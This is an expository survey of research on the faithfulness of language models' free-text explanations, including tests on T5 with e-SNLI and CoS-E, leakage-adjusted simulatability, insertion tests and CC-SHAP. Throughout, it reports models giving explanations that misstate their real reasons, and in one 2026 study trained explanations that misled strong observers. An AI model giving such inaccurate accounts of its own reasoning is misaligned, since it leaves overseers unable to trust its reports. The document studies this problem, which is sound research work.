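An explanation can be faithful only if it depends on some of the same things as the answer it explains. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested T5 models for this link in two ways. They used the e-SNLI dataset and two versions of the CoS-E dataset, version 1.0 with three answer choices per question and version 1.11 with five. All their models started from T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters.

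### Pipelines and joint models

WT5 is a joint model, in which one network writes both the label and the explanation. A pipeline uses two separately trained networks. The first reads the question and writes an explanation, and the second picks an answer after receiving only that explanation and the list of possible answers.

A pipeline may be unfaithful even though its answering network sees only the explanation. The network could be responding to the phrasing instead of the stated reason, as experiments by Camburu and colleagues suggested. The design also assumes that the explanation contains everything needed to find the answer, which is reasonable when the explanation is a passage copied from a document, as in most earlier pipelines.

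It is less reasonable for everyday knowledge. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." People wrote such explanations to go with the question, but the answering network has to answer without the question.

The table shows how often T5 models found the correct answer, in percent.

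| What the answering model receives | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Human explanation only | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Question and human explanation | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Pipeline's explanation only | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Joint model's explanation only | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Joint model's own answers, for comparison | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |

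On CoS-E v1.11, human explanations alone give an accuracy of 68.63%, and adding the question raises it to 80.84%. Part of this gap probably comes from the unrelated duplicates that make up about 20% of the explanations in this version. On those, a model without the question can do little better than guess among five answers, while a model with the question would get about 62% right, which alone could produce a gap of about 8 points. The gap is still 5.6 points on version 1.0, which doesn't have this problem. Giving the answering network the question as well would close the gap, but the network could then ignore the explanation, so the pipeline would no longer be faithful by construction.

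The pipeline does much worse with explanations that it writes itself. It scores 45.45% on CoS-E v1.11, while a single network that has half as many parameters and writes no explanations scores 61.75%. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that because the explaining network writes a reason before there is a label to explain, it must implicitly predict an answer, even though it was never trained on the labels.

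The joint model's explanations lead to the correct answer more often than the pipeline's do. But on all three datasets, their score is within three points of the joint model's own accuracy, as one would expect if the explanations mostly reveal the label the model has just written. The higher score is therefore good evidence that the explanations match the labels, but not that they give the model's reasons.

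### Scoring an explanation automatically

Wiegreffe and colleagues evaluated more than 250,000 outputs, too many for human ratings. They scored explanations by how much they help another T5 model find the correct answer:

quality = accuracy(question and explanation) − accuracy(question only)

For the human explanations in CoS-E v1.11, this difference is 80.84 − 61.75 = 19.09. It is −6.06 for the joint model's explanations and −12.77 for the pipeline's, so both sets of explanations make the other model less accurate.

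The scores can be negative because the measure compares the other model's answer with the correct answer rather than with the joint model's answer. Suppose the joint model wrongly answers "indigestion" and explains that answer well. The other model follows the explanation, also answers "indigestion", and is marked wrong. A low score can mean either a poor explanation or a good explanation of a wrong answer, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge.

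The more usual measure, simulatability, is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the answer the model gave. Wiegreffe and colleagues couldn't use it because the noise in their experiment often kept the model from giving a recognizable answer.

### Adding noise to the input

Their first test, robustness equivalence, checks whether the label and the explanation withstand noise equally well. They added a random number to every component of every input embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and increased its variance in steps of 5. If one output stayed intact while the other broke down, the two would probably come from largely separate processes. For the hamburger question, the joint model produced the following:

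| Noise variance | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | have fun | A statement that people are only trying to have fun |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | have fun | Much like the one at 0, with the hamburger and friends added |
| 20 | None | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 25 | None | "is the only thing that is", then a row of quotation marks |
| 30 | None | "a indigestion", repeated many times |
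| 35 | None | A row of punctuation marks |

The full CoS-E v1.0 dataset shows the same pattern. Accuracy drops most between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality is lowest at 20. Most of the label changes occur between 10 and 20 on CoS-E v1.11 and between 15 and 30 on e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that labels and explanations are strongly associated in all three cases.

However, strong noise may make any two outputs fail together. It damages every input word before the encoder processes any of them, so a model that translated the question and counted its words might fail at both around the same noise level. A useful control would add the same noise to two separate models, one that only answers and one that only explains. If they also broke down between 15 and 20, the joint model's result would be little evidence of a link inside it. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained both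 kinds of model but report noise results only for the joint one.

The scoring also makes the two curves more alike. Explanation quality depends on the correct answer, so it tends to fall whenever noise makes the model switch to a wrong label, even if the new explanation fits that label perfectly. And when the model leaves out the word "explanation" between its label and its reason, the label counts as wrong because its end can't be identified. This is why accuracy falls to zero instead of to the level of guessing.

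In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a larger T5 model and found many cases of this kind. One question asks what is likely to happen if you do housework all day. Up to a variance of 10, the model answered "get tired". At 15, it answered "backache" and began its explanation with "Backache is a condition of being tired." At 20, it answered "boredom", and its explanation was about boredom.

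These explanations clearly depend on the label, as expected, since the model writes the label first. But they may be unrelated to why the model switched from "get tired" to "backache".

An answer and its explanation can also be equally stable when they are barely related. Another CoS-E question asks what a computer might cause for someone who uses it to talk to their granddaughter. The joint model wrongly answered "stress" at every variance up to 15. It explained that people use computers to communicate with a granddaughter, and later that they use them to talk to people. Neither explanation gives a reason for stress, but the example still fits robustness equivalence because both outputs hold up until 15 and collapse at 20.

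### Removing the important words

The other test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the input words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the importance of each input token with gradients:

a(xᵢ) = Σₖ ‖∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁

Here xᵢ is the embedding of input token i, and ℓₖ is the model's score, before the softmax, for the k-th token it wrote. The gradient ∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ gives how fast that score changes with each component of the embedding, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Adding these sums over the tokens of the label gives each input token's importance for the label, and adding them over the tokens of the explanation gives its importance for the explanation.

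The absolute values prevent large effects from canceling out. If an embedding had two components with gradients of 0.3 and −0.3, a plain sum would be 0, while the formula gives 0.6. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that absolute values were better than plain sums at identifying words the model needed.

They then used a procedure called Remove and Retrain:

1. Rank the input tokens of every example by their importance for the label.
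2. Hide the top 10%, 20% or 30% in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure the quality of its explanations.
4. Compare the result with a model trained on data with the same share of tokens hidden at random.

Without retraining on inputs with hidden tokens, a model might fail just because the input looked unfamiliar. The reverse test measured label accuracy after hiding the tokens that mattered most for the explanation.

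The test found agreement in both directions on all three datasets. Hiding the explanation's important words lowered label accuracy more than hiding random words did, though less than hiding the label's own important words. Hiding the label's important words also damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did. This second result is harder to interpret because the quality score first falls as explanations get worse, then rises as the model that takes them as input stops using them. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore count a score below the random baseline as greater damage while the score is falling, and a score above the baseline as greater damage once it is rising.

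Doing better than random words is only weak evidence of a link. "Hamburger" and "friends" carry more information than "a" and "with" for almost any task, so hiding them would probably hurt two unrelated networks as well. Because the researchers retrain the model, the test also shows which words a new model needs to learn the task, and these may differ from the words the original model used.

The importance scores are uncertain. Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried multiplying each gradient by the embedding, and this variant did about as well as the original in a test that hid words. Yet the two methods shared only 17% of the tokens in their top 10%, 24% in their top 20% and 31% in their top 30%. Random selections would share about 10%, 20% and 30%, so the two methods mostly ranked different words as important.

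The two outputs also differ in a plot for the hamburger question. The label depended heavily on the words "have fun" in the list of choices, while the explanation depended more evenly on the input, with peaks at words such as "trying".

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticize both tests for loosely defined thresholds and for design choices that Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't justify or vary. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, hides random sets of input tokens to estimate how much each token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions directly using cosine similarity. If three tokens contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the answer and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation, the similarity is 0.26, whereas identical contributions would give 1.

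Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 decoder-only models on e-SNLI, where the models wrote the explanation after the answer. Average scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, which suggests that the answers and explanations depended on quite different words. This result may not apply to T5, because these models had no training on e-SNLI and several did no better at the task than guessing.

### A model that passes both tests with false reasons

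Wiegreffe and colleagues call the properties they tested necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A joint model could have these properties and still answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a word for sleeping, whatever the premise says. It would then complete a template saying that a person can't do the activities in the premise and the hypothesis at the same time. Given the earlier premise about someone getting ready to bowl and the hypothesis "A person is napping on the couch", its explanation would be that a person can't bowl and nap at the same time.

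This model would pass the noise test. It can still recognize "napping" under mild noise, so both the label and the explanation stay the same. When the noise is too strong for it to recognize the word, it loses its only clue to the label and has no activity to put in the template.

It would also pass the test of important words, because "napping" determines the label and is one of the two words the explanation depends on most. Hiding the words important to either the label or the explanation would therefore ruin the other.

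But the explanation is false, because the model never compared the two activities. If the premise were "A person is asleep on the couch", it would still answer "contradiction" and explain that a person can't sleep and nap at the same time.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue more generally that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and that a model could produce consistent answers and explanations using entirely separate parameters. They acknowledge that CC-SHAP has the same limitation.

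In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made real models give the same answer for different, known reasons. For example, they could change one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another copy to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is true of only the first. A good measure of faithfulness should give the first copy a higher score for the Berlin explanation than for the London one.

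Seven measures, including simulatability and CC-SHAP, were tested on two decoder-only models, and all seven often failed to beat random choice. The two tests of Wiegreffe and colleagues were not included, but in any case they assess a model over a whole dataset and can't show which of two explanations is true.

### Label leakage

Simulatability has its own problem, which Hase and colleagues call label leakage. An explanation leaks the label if an observer can work out the model's answer from the explanation alone. For example, a T5 model answered "exhaustion" to a question about marathon runners and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI leak the label. They don't consider leakage a fault in an explanation, but it makes simulatability scores hard to interpret.

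Their solution, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), computes the benefit of explanations separately for those that leak and those that don't, then takes the average:

LAS = ½ (benefit when leaking + benefit when not leaking)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the label and raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 40%. Accuracy rises by 16 points overall, but LAS is (20 − 20)/2, or 0.

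The table shows results with another T5 model as the observer. "Accuracy" is how often the observer predicted the answer when given both the question and the explanation. The CoS-E figures are for version 1.0.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI LAS | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| T5, explaining its chosen answer | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
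| T5, explaining every possible answer before choosing | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |

The model in the middle row is closest to WT5. On CoS-E, its explanations helped the observer predict more answers than human explanations did, but mainly because they revealed the answer. The advantage disappeared after the adjustment for leakage.

However, LAS is not very stable. When Hase and colleagues retrained the models from other random starting points, the score of −1.31 became 0.32 and 6.33. With a different model as the observer, the score for human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Three of the researchers also acted as the observer on 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, but their LAS scores for individual examples correlated with T5's at only 0.29.

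Adjusting for leakage also doesn't exclude empty explanations. Chen and colleagues turned questions and their correct answers into statements such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." These statements scored high on both LAS and the quality measure of Wiegreffe and colleagues. *RORA* (2024) points out that LAS is undefined if every explanation in a dataset leaks the label, because the non-leaking group is then empty.

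Chen and colleagues' REV measures only the information an explanation adds beyond such a restatement. It is the logarithm of the label's probability given the restatement and the explanation, minus the logarithm of its probability given the restatement alone. By this measure, the human explanations in e-SNLI add very little, averaging 0.08, compared with 0.79 for ECQA, the more careful dataset of everyday-knowledge explanations. Many e-SNLI explanations follow a template such as "A implies B".

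### Testing the measures

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, compared several measures of whether an explanation is consistent with a label. They needed an explanation whose consistency was beyond doubt, so they used the model's own label as its explanation. They then set three requirements for a good measure:

- It should give this explanation the highest score.
- Its score should stay about the same if the label is reworded and change a lot if another label replaces it.
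- Its score should not depend on how good the model is at the task.

None of the existing measures met all three requirements. The third matters most for the noise experiment, because noise makes the model worse at the task. Chan and colleagues compared scores for examples the model answered correctly with scores for those it answered wrongly. The explanation reveals the model's label completely in both cases, so the difference should be close to zero.

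| Observer | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained T5, learns the correct labels | 20.2 | 27.6 | 22.6 |
| Pretrained T5, learns the model's labels | 33.0 | 23.2 | 25.5 |
| T5 without pretraining, learns the model's labels | 1.9 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The top row is closest to Wiegreffe and colleagues' measure, although Chan and colleagues score the observer on the model's labels instead of the correct ones. A difference of 20 points or more suggests that some of the drop in explanation quality under noise came from the drop in accuracy.

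Chan and colleagues suggest that a pretrained observer relies on its own knowledge as well as the explanation. Their proposed measure, in the bottom row, starts from an observer with random parameters. It improved on the best existing measures by 41.7% on the first requirement and 42.9% on the third. The measure in the top row was still the best overall on the second requirement. Replacing the original label with another on CoS-E v1.11 changed the top-row measure's score by 84 points and the new measure's by 26.

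Chan and colleagues also had five people act as observers on 50 questions. They replaced each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", to keep the observers from using their own knowledge. The bare label then scored 71.6, compared with 51.6 when people could read the text normally.

The first requirement also reveals a limit of all such measures. An explanation that only repeats the label is perfectly consistent with it but doesn't show why the model chose it. REV is meant to score such an explanation near zero. Chan and colleagues conclude that consistency alone can't capture faithfulness, and that the field should move beyond it.

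Researchers still use simulatability, but they now usually ask observers to predict how a model will answer a changed version of the question, so an explanation that gives away the original answer is less helpful. The results so far conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations helped observers make these predictions for every model it evaluated. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any of five observers. After the models were trained to explain their behavior, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the models' answers.

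## Counterfactual tests of self-explanations

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows what caused the answer, so counterfactual tests introduce a known cause. A researcher inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the word must have contributed, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

Atanasova, Camburu et al. (2023) applied this idea to T5 in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. In one e-SNLI example, the premise is "Two women having drinks at the bar" and the hypothesis is "Three women are at a bar." The model answered "contradiction" and explained that two women are not three women. When the hypothesis became "Three women are together at a bar", it answered "entailment" and explained, "Two women are three women." Adding "together" changed the answer, but the word doesn't appear in the new explanation,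 which therefore fails the test.

### The insertion test on T5

Atanasova and colleagues trained four systems, all starting from the encoder-decoder T5-Base, on each of three datasets: e-SNLI, the three-choice version of CoS-E, and ComVE, where the model picks the nonsensical sentence. The systems differed in whether one network or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation could depend on the answer.

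To find words that change the model's answer, Atanasova and colleagues trained another T5-Base as an editor. During training, the editor received an input with one to three neighboring tokens hidden, along with the model's answer for the full input, and learned to fill in the hidden tokens. At test time, they gave it a different answer, and it generated words to fit that answer. It made four proposals at each of four random positions. For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs.

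The table combines both kinds of insertion and shows results for the system most like WT5, in which one network writes the answer and then the explanation. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Examples where the answer changed | Of those, explanation left out the inserted words | Failures among all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 63.8 | 48.6 | 31.1 |
| CoS-E | 56.8 | 85.6 | 48.6 |
| ComVE | 58.1 | 73.8 | 42.9 |

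The other three systems failed slightly more often, on 35% to 37% of e-SNLI examples, 51% to 59% of CoS-E examples and 48% to 52% of ComVE examples. Writing the explanation before the answer therefore didn't help.

These figures don't estimate how often T5's explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Each example was tested with up to 32 insertions and counted as a failure if any one of them failed, so trying more words would raise the rate. But an example can't fail if no insertion changes its answer, even if its explanation is false.

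Some failures may also occur because the inserted words are rare. On e-SNLI, random words changed the answer less often than the editor's words (37% of examples against 55%), but when they did, the explanation left them out more often (55% against 41%). Atanasova and colleagues suspect that this is because the random words are rare in the dataset. In a ComVE example, the random word "ardently" produced the sentence "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes". Probably few of the human explanations used for training contain "ardently", so the model may leave the word out whether or not it affected the answer.

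The test looks for the inserted words themselves, so a paraphrase would count as an omission. One of the researchers checked 800 outputs for paraphrases and found none.

### Rebuilding an input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues' second test checks whether the stated reason is enough to produce the answer. They turn the explanation into a new input and run the model on it. If the explanation gives the model's real reason, the answer should stay the same.

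Most explanations in e-SNLI follow templates, so a new premise and hypothesis can be rebuilt from them. In one example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis says they are having a chat before going in to work. The model predicted "neutral" and generated the explanation that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. The premise rebuilt from this explanation is "People are talking", and the hypothesis is "They are having a chat." The model predicted "entailment" for the new pair, which contradicts its explanation.

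On ComVE, the test replaces the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. One model had to pick the nonsensical sentence from "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks". It correctly picked the second and gave the explanation "Monkeys have short necks." When that explanation replaced the giraffe sentence, the model picked the explanation as nonsensical, and its new explanation was that monkeys have long necks.

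The four systems failed on 7.7% to 9.7% of all e-SNLI examples. But Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild an input for only 39% to 45% of them, so the failure rate among the examples they tested was about 17% to 24%. On ComVE, they could rebuild every input, and the systems failed on 22.7% to 40.3%. A system that chose at random between the two sentences would fail 50% of the time. The WT5-like system did worst here, although it had done best on the insertion test, so neither test alone is enough to rank the systems. CoS-E explanations have no regular form, and the researchers found no rule for turning them into questions.

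Failures in this test could also occur because rebuilt inputs are often unlike the training data, or because ComVE explanations such as "Lawyers do not treat people" contain negations that may confuse the model. The stated reason might then have led to the prediction in the original sentence but not on its own.

### Searching for contradictory explanations

Contradictions between a model's explanations can also show that they are unreliable. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) looked for such contradictions in the recurrent encoder-decoder with attention from the original e-SNLI study, where a second network chose the label from the explanation alone.

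The search keeps the premise fixed and looks for a new hypothesis:

1. Turn the model's explanation into statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by switching templates. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep."
2. Give each contradictory statement to a reverse model, which has learned to guess the hypothesis from a premise and an explanation.
3. Run the original model on the guessed hypothesis.
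4. Record a contradiction if its new explanation exactly matches one of the statements from the first step.

Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model gave the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." When the hypothesis was "The guy is outside", the model answered "contradiction" and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

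The search started from 9,824 test examples and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. People judged 82% of a sample of the new hypotheses to be realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs, or 4.5% of the number of test examples. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had found none.

WT5 also generates contradictory explanations. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, sped up the search for contradictions by also adding negations and by taking antonyms and unrelated nouns from a database of everyday knowledge. On a 220-million-parameter WT5, their search found contradictions for 12.9% of e-SNLI examples in 40 minutes, while the older search found them for 2.2% in ten days. In one case, WT5 generated the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike", then contradicted it when "is on a motorbike" became "is riding a motorbike". Adding relevant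 facts from the database to the input lowered the search's success rate only to 11.5%. On CoS-E, the faster search found only 13 contradictions.

A contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, a model answering questions about a picture might detect a dog when processing one question but miss it when processing another. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both be accurate reports of how it reached its answers. WT5 may likewise have treated dirt bikes as motorbikes in one run and not in the other. The contradiction shows a fault in the explanations or in the decisions, but identifying which requires a different test.

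### What a missing or repeated word shows

The insertion test has a related weakness, because an inserted word may change the answer indirectly. For example, "together" might have led T5 to overlook the difference between two and three. The explanation "Two women are three women" would then describe the mistaken step but not the word that triggered it. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it to be rare when words are only added, and they leave measuring its frequency to future work. They also argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway, because adding it changed the answer.

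A short explanation can also be incomplete without being false. For the CoS-E question "Where can books be read?", inserting "outside" changed T5's answer from "table" to "backpack". The new explanation, that books are usually stored in backpacks, doesn't mention "outside" but may well have been part of the reason.

On the other hand, an explanation can pass too easily. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model could pass every time by copying its whole input into the explanation. A useful explanation has to mention the words that mattered and leave out those that didn't. They also object to counting only changes in the top answer, because a word that moves a probability from 49% to 51% may then count as a cause, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

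They therefore measure the size of the change with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of label y before and after the insertion. In one example, the premise has four horses pulling a carriage and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny." Inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a distance of 0.70. The explanation did mention "joyous". The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

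Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2, a family of decoder-only models, and the new score reversed the original test's ranking of two datasets. When the largest model answered before explaining, its explanations failed the original test less often on ECQA (24.1%) than on e-SNLI (29.3%). But the new score, a correlation, was much lower on ECQA (0.083) than on e-SNLI (0.411). ECQA explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

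The argument about copying applies to any architecture, but the correlations come only from Llama 2, which was given 20 sample explanations in its prompt instead of being trained on thousands. T5 also assigns a probability to each label, so researchers could compute the same score for it. T5 might copy less, because the explanations it learned to write from e-SNLI are short.

Neither version of the test measures how an explanation uses the word. The explanation "Two women together are three women" would pass, though it is no better a reason than the one that failed. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation can score well if it mentions the right words.

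### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure only self-consistency. Their objection also applies to the insertion and reconstruction tests, which compare a model's outputs before and after an edit without examining the process that produced the answer.

Siegel and colleagues reply that changing an input does reveal something about this process. If inserting a word shifts the model's probabilities, the model's decision depends on that word in that context, and a researcher can check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. They add that looking inside a model isn't automatically more reliable. For example, one method tried to detect from a model's internal vectors whether the model represents a statement as true, but later work found that the method often picks up unrelated features.

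The reply is more convincing for explanations that fail than for those that pass. An explanation that fails has left out something the answer depended on, but one that passes may include the word only because T5 attended to the input again after generating its answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, needs no edits of this kind. It compares how much each token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, using Shapley values from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding the token raises the probability of the output, over all orders in which the tokens could be added.

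Suppose an input has two tokens, "napping" and "bowl". The probability of the answer is 0.3 with both hidden, 0.5 with only "napping" visible, 0.4 with only "bowl" visible and 0.9 with both visible. "Napping" adds 0.2 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.35. "Bowl" adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.6, the full rise from 0.3 to 0.9. CC-SHAP divides each value by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 0.58 and 0.42. It repeats this calculation for each token of the explanation, averages the results across those tokens, and compares the averages with the values for the answer.

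A real input has too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples them, which still takes about four minutes per example. The method shows where the answer and explanation rely on different words, but it too measures only self-consistency.

When Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and eight existing tests on the same 11 decoder-only models, the results varied widely by test. One Llama 2 model passed between 1% and 65% of the time on e-SNLI, depending on the test. Of the existing tests, the insertion test agreed with CC-SHAP most often. Edits hardly changed the output of GPT-2, the weakest model, which gave it a perfect score on some tests and zero on others.

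No published study seems to have applied CC-SHAP to an encoder-decoder. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extends the method to decoders that also process images. The method could also be applied to T5, since it requires only hiding input tokens and reading output probabilities. Researchers would have to decide how to treat the label, which is in the target prefix when T5 writes the explanation. If they measured only the encoder's input, they would miss the label's influence on the explanation.

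### Testing the metrics

The benchmark by Zaman and Srivastava, which gives models known false beliefs such as Berlin being the capital of France, has three tasks besides fact-checking. In the counting task, a model might have to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, because grapes and kiwifruit are fruits. A model that believes countertops are fruit and grapes are furniture would also get two, but by counting "countertop" and "kiwifruit".

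In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava created these beliefs by putting false facts in the prompt. They wrote the pairs of explanations themselves, so that one matched the model's belief and the other didn't. The table shows how often each metric ranked the matching explanation above the other when the explanation came after the answer. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen2.5 7B and the second is for Gemma 2 9B, both decoder-only models.

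| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Insertion test | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

The zeros probably come from ties rather than from false explanations scoring higher. A metric succeeds only if it scores the true explanation strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. The insertion test only passes or fails an explanation, so two explanations of the same answer will often get the same result. Results for four other metrics, which test reasoning that comes before the answer, support this reading. On fact-checking with Qwen, they scored 0.008 to 0.278 as yes-or-no tests and 0.493 to 0.824 after Zaman and Srivastava turned them into graded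 scores. Still, a metric that nearly always ties can't identify which of two explanations is true.

CC-SHAP rarely ties, so it is fair to compare its scores with the 0.5 expected from guessing. Outside the analogy task, it does little better than that. Its 0.898 on analogies is hard to interpret, because Zaman and Srivastava found that the models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly true explanation than to the false one less than half the time on that task. The models may not have acquired the false beliefs there, in which case the "true" explanations weren't true of them.

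The problem with ties would also arise for T5, because it comes from the scoring. It is not known whether CC-SHAP would be as close to chance for T5. To find out, researchers would have to put two different false claims in T5's input and confirm that its answers depend on them, because a T5 model trained on e-SNLI might ignore such claims.

### Model size and counterfactual self-explanations

Recent work suggests that larger models explain themselves more faithfully. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) compared 75 language models from 13 families using refined versions of the insertion test. Larger, more capable models did better on every metric. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no such trend, but they tested far fewer models and used 100 examples per task.

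If the trend also holds for encoder-decoders, larger versions of T5 fail less often than the tested ones. The insertion, reconstruction and contradiction results for T5 all come from models with 220 million parameters. Jang and colleagues left out the 11-billion-parameter WT5 because it would have taken too much computing power.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had the models propose the changes themselves. A model classifies a text, edits it as little as possible so that its own answer should change, and then classifies the edited text in a separate run. This test could expose the imaginary movie-review model that relies on exclamation marks, because changing "terrible" to "wonderful" wouldn't change its answer.

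One study tested ten decoder-only models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. The share of edits that changed the answer correlated with model size at 0.87 and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence.

Prompting a model to name its main reasons before editing made its explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits became smaller and matched the human evidence better, but they changed the answer less often.

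But a successful edit doesn't require self-knowledge. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so larger models may succeed more often because they understand the task better. Comparing how often the same edits change other models' answers would help separate self-knowledge from task understanding. The test doesn't work on WT5 as it is, because WT5 wasn't trained to edit its input on request. A version trained to do so might only learn which edits people would make.

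Self-explanations can also serve as worked examples in a prompt. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from people, the model itself and a separate language model, using four instruction-tuned models and six benchmarks. Adding explanations often improved accuracy on classification tasks. Explanations from a separate model often helped a lot and were competitive with human ones.

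Dhaini and colleagues found that choosing worked examples whose self-explanations scored highest on faithfulness brought only small average gains, and that faithfulness metrics often disagreed about which ones to choose. This is weak evidence about the value of faithfulness, because the examples were questions the model had originally answered wrongly, and it was made to write new explanations for correct answers it hadn't given. The results also concern models that learn from examples in a prompt, and they would carry over to T5 only if explanations in its input affected it in a similar way.

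### Training models to describe their own computations

WT5 learned to imitate human explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on the results of experiments on the models themselves. In one experiment, which resembles the insertion test, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether removing the hint changed the model's answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

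In a second experiment, while the model processed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced some of its internal vectors with those from "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. The table shows the percentage of predictions for Qwen3-8B, a decoder-only model, that were completely correct.

| Model making the prediction | Removing the hint | Swapping vectors |
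|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although about half of the answers changed. Its ability to report the hint's effect therefore came almost entirely from training. Qwen3-8B also learned to predict its own behavior better than Llama did, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations.

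A third experiment complicates this claim. Models described what kind of text activates a given internal feature, for example "city names". Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features. But two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version, scored 77.0 and 77.1 on the same features, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal vectors rather than from being the same model, as Li and colleagues also suspect.

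The trained copy isn't strictly explaining itself, because training changes its parameters while the original's stay fixed. The hints also all had the same form, so the 83.4% figure may not hold for subtler influences, such as the word "together" in the e-SNLI example.

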